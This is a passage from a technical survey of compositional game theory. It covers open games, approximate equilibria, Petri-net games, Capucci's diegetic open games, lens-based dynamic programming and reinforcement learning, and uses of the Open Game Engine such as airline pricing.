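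The theorems also concern only Nash equilibrium. *Morphisms of open games* (2017) had noted that open games build in this solution concept, and the Nash product builds it into the newer games too. In their talk, Capucci and colleagues asked whether another way of combining selection functions, developed by Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva, could produce subgame perfection instead. They left this open, along with sequential equilibrium and infinite trees.

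The translated games also make little use of coplay. Payoffs travel back up the tree unchanged, without anything like the discounting in Hedges's repeated decisions or the purchase in the champagne example. Capucci and colleagues call their translation a "sanity check" and say it produces only a small subclass of open games. The translation isn't always the most natural representation either. The hidden-move example is really a simultaneous game, which a modeller could build more directly by placing two decisions in parallel.

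A more serious limitation is that preferences don't compose as well as arenas do. When two games run in sequence or in parallel, the Nash product combines their selection functions, but there is no standard rule for combining them under reparametrisation or either kind of choice. This is because you can't tell from two separate selection functions whether one person holds both. In the example with the shared payoff, the Nash product of two argmaxes accepts (L, L) and (R, R), but argmax over pairs accepts only (R, R).

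A modeller therefore has to build the whole arena first and add preferences last. This weakens the original promise that the equilibria of a game come from its parts. The valuation u still comes from the parts, but the search for a player's best strategy must cover all of that player's decisions together. A player with ten decisions, each between two moves, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies. Capucci and colleagues hoped to find a uniform way of assigning argmax to arenas, which would let games compose as freely as arenas do.

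### Approximate equilibria

Exact equilibria can be hard to compute, and they may be meaningless when payoffs are uncertain. In *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, Ghani (2025) counts a choice as approximately optimal if it is exactly optimal for some payoff function that differs from the real one by at most ε everywhere. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9, and ε is 0.5. Lowering the first by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 makes them equal, so the second option qualifies. In general, a player who uses argmax in this approximate sense gets at most 2ε less than the best possible payoff.

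For simultaneous play, Ghani proves that the approximate equilibria of a Nash product, under this notion, are exactly the equilibria of the product of the approximated games. The proof requires that we can always tell whether two moves are the same, which is true for any finite list of moves. For sequential play, Ghani proves only that every approximate equilibrium of the composite is an equilibrium of the two approximated games in sequence. The converse probably cannot be proved, because the nearby payoff function for the first game may not come from any payoff function for the composite.

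The same idea gives a distance between games, roughly the smallest ε at which each game lies within the approximation of the other. If a modeller replaces one component of a simultaneous game with another at distance ε, the resulting game is at most ε from the original.

These results need coplay functions that do not magnify differences in payoffs. Hedges's discounted decisions meet this condition because β is less than 1. Ghani works with the original open games and expects the methods to extend to parametrised lenses "in the obvious way". But some reparametrisations would need care. If one person adds two rewards, as in the joint prisoner's dilemma, an error of ε in each can become an error of 2ε in the sum.

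### Open games and Petri nets

With external choice, each outcome leads to one following arena. But in many organisations, an outcome can start several activities at once, or an activity may have to wait for several others to finish. *Game Petri Nets* (Zhu, 2026) models such systems with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places and make events possible. Some places contain small games. When a game ends, its outcome becomes tokens, which can represent tasks, permissions or resources. These tokens can start, synchronise or block other games.

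Zhu describes composition in open games as "algebraic and exact", but notes that open games have no built-in way to represent shared resources or synchronisation, or to check which situations a system can reach. Zhu treats the two approaches as complementary, since an open game could describe the flow of information inside a single place of the net.

One of Zhu's theorems also bears on the problem of players with several decisions. It applies to nets in which only one game runs at a time and strategies that depend only on the current place. A profile of such strategies is an equilibrium of the whole system exactly when it is an equilibrium of every local game, with the value of whatever follows added to the local payoffs. Zhu identifies this as the one-shot deviation principle, a standard result in game theory. It is enough to check changes to one decision at a time because the test covers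 every place, including those that play never reaches. In the stay-or-go example, the plan to choose left would fail at the second decision, whereas the original open games test that decision only if the player has stayed.

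## Feedback inside the game and its use for learning

Open games with agency can express that one person makes two decisions, but the players' reasoning still happens outside the game. Capucci, who helped design the construction, raised several objections to it. One is that although the definition distinguishes utilities, coutilities and rewards, in most examples they are the same, and coplay only copies the payoffs or discards them. This makes it hard to justify having a backward map.

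Another objection is that the flow of information in an arena doesn't lead to its equilibria, so the modeller has to find them by applying a selection function from outside. Capucci came to see this as a "serious conceptual flaw" because the framework paper defines an agent as a system attached to the boundary where strategies enter and rewards leave. In open games with agency, the preferences are part of the data describing that boundary and the modeller attaches no system to it, so these games have no agents by the framework's own definition.

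The word "diegetic" comes from the study of narrative. Dialogue in a film is diegetic because it belongs to the world of the story, while a voiceover or soundtrack is extra-diegetic. In the earlier games, the players' comparison of alternatives is extra-diegetic because it happens outside the game's dynamics. Capucci's diegetic open games make it part of those dynamics.

### Sending back the whole payoff function

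A player who learns only that her move earned 0 can't tell whether another move would have earned more. Capucci therefore sends back the entire payoff function instead of a single payoff. He fixes a payoff set V, usually the set of lists of N real numbers, one for each player. Utilities are functions Y → V, coutilities are functions X → V, and rewards are functions Ω → V.

With this change, the modeller no longer has to specify coplay. Suppose the later part of a game sends back u : Y → V. We can apply play first and u second, which mathematicians call precomposing u with play, and obtain the payoff u(play(ω, x)) for every strategy ω and state x. The players at this stage can change the strategy but not the state, and whoever moved earlier can change only the state. Coplay therefore sends each of them a function with the other part fixed:

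coplay(ω, x, u) = (u(play(−, x)), u(play(ω, −))).

The first function is the reward for the players at this stage, and the second is the coutility for earlier games.

In the entry game, suppose A stays out and B plans to fight. An ordinary lens sends A only the realised payoff of 0, so the best-response test has to run B's component again to find out what entering would have earned. The diegetic version sends A the function

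out ↦ (0, 2), in ↦ (−1, −1).

B's plan is already built into this function, and A can see directly that entering would be worse.

### Splitting feedback between players

Capucci calls the map that splits a joint payoff function the Nashator. For two players with current strategies ω₁ and ω₂, it is

n(ω₁, ω₂, u) = (u(−, ω₂), u(ω₁, −)).

The Topos Institute's *A dynamic monoidal category for strategic games* (2022) describes this as picking out a row and a column of the payoff matrix. The coplay formula uses the same map to separate the strategy from the state.

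In the earlier game, both players get 1 after (L, L), 2 after (R, R) and 0 after a mismatch. At (L, L), the Nashator gives each player the function L ↦ 1, R ↦ 0, so both prefer to stay. At (L, R), the first player's function is L ↦ 0, R ↦ 2, because the second player's move is fixed at R. The second player's function is L ↦ 1, R ↦ 0. Both players therefore want to switch.

| Current profile | First player's payoffs from L, R | Second player's payoffs from L, R | Best responses |
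|---|---|---|---|
| (L, L) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | (L, L) |
| (L, R) | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | (R, L) |
| (R, L) | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | (L, R) |
| (R, R) | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | (R, R) |

A coalition that controls both moves receives u without the split, so argmax still returns only (R, R), whatever the coalition is currently playing.

The modeller chooses between these cases when building the arena. Converting the play function of the whole game in one step gives joint feedback, so everyone acts as one coalition. Converting each stage separately and then composing them splits the feedback between the stages. In one of Capucci's examples, one player moves in the first and third stages and an opponent moves in the second. Converting the stages separately would treat the first player as two separate players, so Capucci converts the game as a whole, copies the first player's strategy into both stages, and then applies the Nashator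 to separate the two players.

He points out that there is a standard way to break up a coalition but no standard way to form one. To form one, the members would have to agree on how to divide their payoffs, which the rules of the game don't specify.

### Selection lenses and regret

The players enter as selection lenses. A selection lens leaves the current strategy unchanged on the way forwards, and its backward map has the form

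Ω × (Ω → V) → 𝒫(Ω).

The selection function takes the current strategy and the payoff function received as feedback, and returns the set of strategies the player would accept. With argmax, this set doesn't depend on the current strategy, but the definition also allows players for whom it does. Capucci suggests that an element of Ω could then describe a player's attitude to risk as well as their plan, much like one of Harsanyi's types.

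For several players, the Nashator splits the joint payoff function, each selection lens is applied to its own part, and a final step forms every possible profile from the acceptable strategies. This reproduces the Nash product, which the earlier paper had applied from outside.

Theorem 2.8 concerns games in which all players move once, simultaneously, and maximise their own payoffs. Closing such a game with a payoff function gives a function B : Ω → 𝒫(Ω) that sends each profile to the set of best responses to it. The Nash equilibria are the fixed points of B, meaning the profiles ω with ω ∈ B(ω). In the table, these are (L, L) and (R, R).

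The theorem uses a context that sends back the same function u whatever happens in the game. Capucci prefers a version that subtracts the payoff of the actual outcome z:

Δu(z)(z′) = u(z′) − u(z).

He calls this regret. It is how much the payoff would have changed if the outcome had been z′, so a positive number means that the player missed a gain. At (L, L), each player receives L ↦ 0, R ↦ −1 instead of L ↦ 1, R ↦ 0. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which strategy is best, so the equilibria stay the same. But regret requires payoffs that we can subtract, whereas the constant version works for any set V.

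The Topos Institute post builds on Capucci's work but replaces his sets of acceptable strategies with probabilities. After each round, a player works out what each strategy would have earned and sets that strategy's new probability in proportion to the result. If there are two strategies, and one would have earned 2 and the other 1, their new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. This rule models how players adjust rather than giving another definition of Nash equilibrium, since a player may keep using a strategy that always earns less.

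### The analogy with gradient-based learning

Capucci took the idea of diegetic feedback from machine learning. Training a neural network changes its parameters to reduce a loss, which measures the network's errors. Finding which way to change the parameters requires information about how the loss would respond to small changes in them, because the current size of the loss doesn't indicate a direction.

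A covector is a linear function that takes a direction of change and returns the rate at which the loss would rise. Backpropagation carries a covector from the output of the network back to its parameters. Suppose a model computes y = 3ω, and the loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit increase in y. By the chain rule, the loss rises at a rate of 6 per unit increase in ω, so the learner should reduce ω.

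In Capucci's analogy, payoff functions correspond to covectors, and precomposition with play corresponds to backpropagation. The learner still has to turn a covector into a direction of movement. If it can measure distances between parameters, it can find the direction of steepest ascent, in which the value rises most per unit of distance, and move the opposite way to reduce a loss. Argmax has the same role in games, where it turns information about alternatives into a choice among them.

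The analogy fails when several players or parameters share feedback. A covector for two parameters splits into one for each without losing information, because the effect of a small change in both is the sum of the separate effects. The payoff functions of a game don't have this property. At (L, L), each player loses 1 by switching alone, so adding the effects would give a loss of 2 if both switched. In fact they would gain 1 by moving to (R, R), but the Nashator discards the payoff there.

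Capucci traces many characteristic features of non-cooperative games to this loss of joint information. He also points to competitive gradient descent, a training method by Florian Schaefer and Anima Anandkumar, as a case where learners behave more like players. In his reading, their method combines covectors in a way that doesn't split cleanly either. The method suits generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete.

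A smaller mismatch is that steepest ascent chooses one of the directions that the covector evaluates, while a selection function returns a set of strategies, which the payoff function evaluates one at a time. The game must have an extra rule for picking the next move from this set, much as gradient descent must have a rule for the length of each step.

### The shared payoff set and the promised theory

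Using the same payoff set V everywhere creates a problem when games have different numbers of players, because their lists of payoffs have different lengths. Capucci admits that this "defeats the point of compositionality" and that it also lets every player see everyone else's payoffs. He kept the restriction in the paper to simplify the explanation.

In a July 2022 talk on the paper, he gave a more flexible version in which the payoff sets can vary and the Nashator gives each player only their own payoffs. But the modeller again has to supply an ordinary coplay function, which the construction then extends to whole payoff functions. This loses some of the simplicity of deriving coplay from play.

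Capucci also leaves chance and private information for later work. He expects that replacing 𝒫 with a suitable set of probability distributions would give stochastic games, but his theorem doesn't cover them.

A bigger gap concerns equilibria. Theorem 2.8 gives the fixed points of a game after the modeller has closed it. Capucci promised a follow-up that would treat equilibria as a kind of behaviour and describe the equilibria of a composite game in terms of its parts.

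Some of this work appears in Capucci and Myers's *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes* (2023), which describes a general setting with both maps between controlled systems and ways to wire the systems together. Their slides for the accompanying talk show that Nash equilibria correspond to maps into a closed diegetic game from a trivial system that always stays where it is. Such a map exists only where the game also allows the players to stay put. This gives equilibria a natural place in the theory, but it doesn't yet give a rule for computing the equilibria of a composite game from its parts.

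The longer paper by Capucci and Myers (2024), *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products*, develops the mathematics of maps that depend on parameters or other context. This mathematics is much more general than game theory, and the promised account of composite equilibria doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

### Dynamic programming with lenses

Hedges and Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto connected lenses to learning in a different way. They start from a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state and chooses a move. The move determines a payoff U and the next state, possibly with some randomness. A strategy σ : X → Y, which computer scientists call a policy, prescribes a move in every state. Dynamic programming finds a good strategy by alternately estimating the value of the current strategy and improving it.

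Let v(x) be an estimate of the total discounted payoff from state x onwards. If the next state is certain, the first step replaces v with

v′(x) = U(x, σ(x)) + βv(next(x, σ(x))).

If the current move gives a reward of 5, the next state has an estimated value of 10, and β is 0.9, then the new estimate is 5 + 0.9 · 10 = 14. With finitely many states and a fixed strategy, each round multiplies the largest error by at most β, so the estimates converge to the true values.

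*Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2022) showed that this step can be done by composing lenses. The forward map moves to the next state, and the backward map adds the current payoff to the discounted future value, as in the repeated decision from Hedges's thesis. Adding another copy of the lens in front of v performs another round of the calculation. Random transitions require the more general lenses with a hidden memory, as in Bayesian open games.

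The second step chooses the best move in each state, given the current estimates. It can't take the same form, because comparing moves requires the value of v at several next states, and a lens evaluates v at only one. Capucci's whole payoff functions contain the information for this comparison, but in the 2022 paper Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto kept ordinary payoffs and improved the strategy with a separate maximisation procedure outside the lenses.

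Dynamic programming requires the agent to know the rules of its environment, whereas reinforcement learning lets it learn from experience without knowing them. In *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) described several of the main reinforcement learning algorithms with parametrised lenses. One is SARSA, which updates its estimate of an action's value using the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the next action. Suppose the current estimate is 8, the reward is 2 and the estimate for the next action is 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the update is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the target has a weight of 0.1, the estimate rises from 8 to 8.3.

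In their construction, one lens computes the target of 11, and a larger lens contains the learner's model. The larger lens's forward map turns the learner's estimates into a strategy, and its backward map turns experience into a correction. The paper covers only single learners in detail and leaves the general conditions for convergence to later work. A Strathclyde thesis supervised by Hedges and Ghani, *Categorical models in control theory & reinforcement learning* (2026), continues this research.

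### The Open Game Engine

The Open Game Engine is software for building open games and checking their equilibria. In the June 2025 CyberCat Institute post *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine*, Hedges explained how his team adapted the engine for learning. The institute also applies it to smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain.

The code represents an open game by two functions. The play function takes a strategy profile and returns a lens, which includes both the forward and backward maps despite the function's name. The evaluate function assesses a strategy profile in a given context. In the mathematical theory, this assessment is a yes or no answer to whether the profile is an equilibrium.

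The engine returns a diagnostic record for each decision, with the move and its payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and what the player could and could not observe. For the profile "stay out, accommodate if entered" in the entry game, A's record would show a payoff of 0 from staying out and a possible payoff of 1 from entering. An economist can then see who wants to deviate and how much they would gain, and can repeat the check for many values of a parameter.

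For learning, Hedges's team changed the engine so that the boundary for strategies and rewards outputs the payoff of the current strategy instead of a diagnostic record. An optimiser outside the game reads this payoff, adjusts the strategy and runs the game again. Composition of lenses still calculates how payoffs flow between the parts, but the decision component no longer searches for the best move. Keeping the optimiser separate also lets the programmers use faster data structures than the open games code allows.

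The engine sends out one payoff at a time, and the optimiser learns by trying different strategies. Capucci's games instead send each player a whole payoff function and make the comparison inside the game, so this setup does not implement his selection lenses. The optimiser still acts through the same boundary as an agent in the framework paper, and Hedges credits that paper with explaining why such uses of the engine work.

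The practice began before the theory, in 2019, when Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss used the engine to reproduce a model of countries deciding whether to cut emissions under the threat of climate collapse. They checked the results against Barfuss's own program, but Hedges recalls that the first version "almost melted my CPU" before it converged. Zahn and a colleague later built a more robust version to study whether pricing algorithms learn to collude.

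### Pricing airline tickets

CyberCat Institute's *The Untapped Potential of Game Theory in Revenue Management* (2025) describes a six-month pilot project with a major airline. Companies that sell tickets or hotel rooms usually set prices by forecasting demand. According to the post, their models rarely include competitors explicitly, although competitors' behaviour affects the data used in the forecasts.

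In the pilot, a strategy describes how an airline changes its prices over time. Hedges thinks the market is a good fit for open games because connecting flights link many smaller markets. He therefore expects the method to outperform traditional models, but the post includes no results to test this.

One way the team can use the model is to fix one airline's strategy and let the other learn the best response, which is an ordinary dynamic programming problem with strong convergence guarantees. This finds a good response to that particular competitor, but not necessarily an equilibrium, because the competitor might then want to change its prices.

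Alternatively, both airlines can learn at once. Each then faces an environment that changes as the other learns, and there are few guarantees that the process will converge. In the shared-payoff game, for example, if the players start at (L, R) and each switches to the best response to the other's last move, they alternate between (R, L) and (L, R) forever. If the second player instead stays at R, the first switches to R and stops.

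Learning algorithms usually adjust more gradually than this, and Hedges says that in his team's experience simultaneous learning usually works very well. When it converges, the result can still depend on the starting point, since players who start at (L, L) in the same game stay there.
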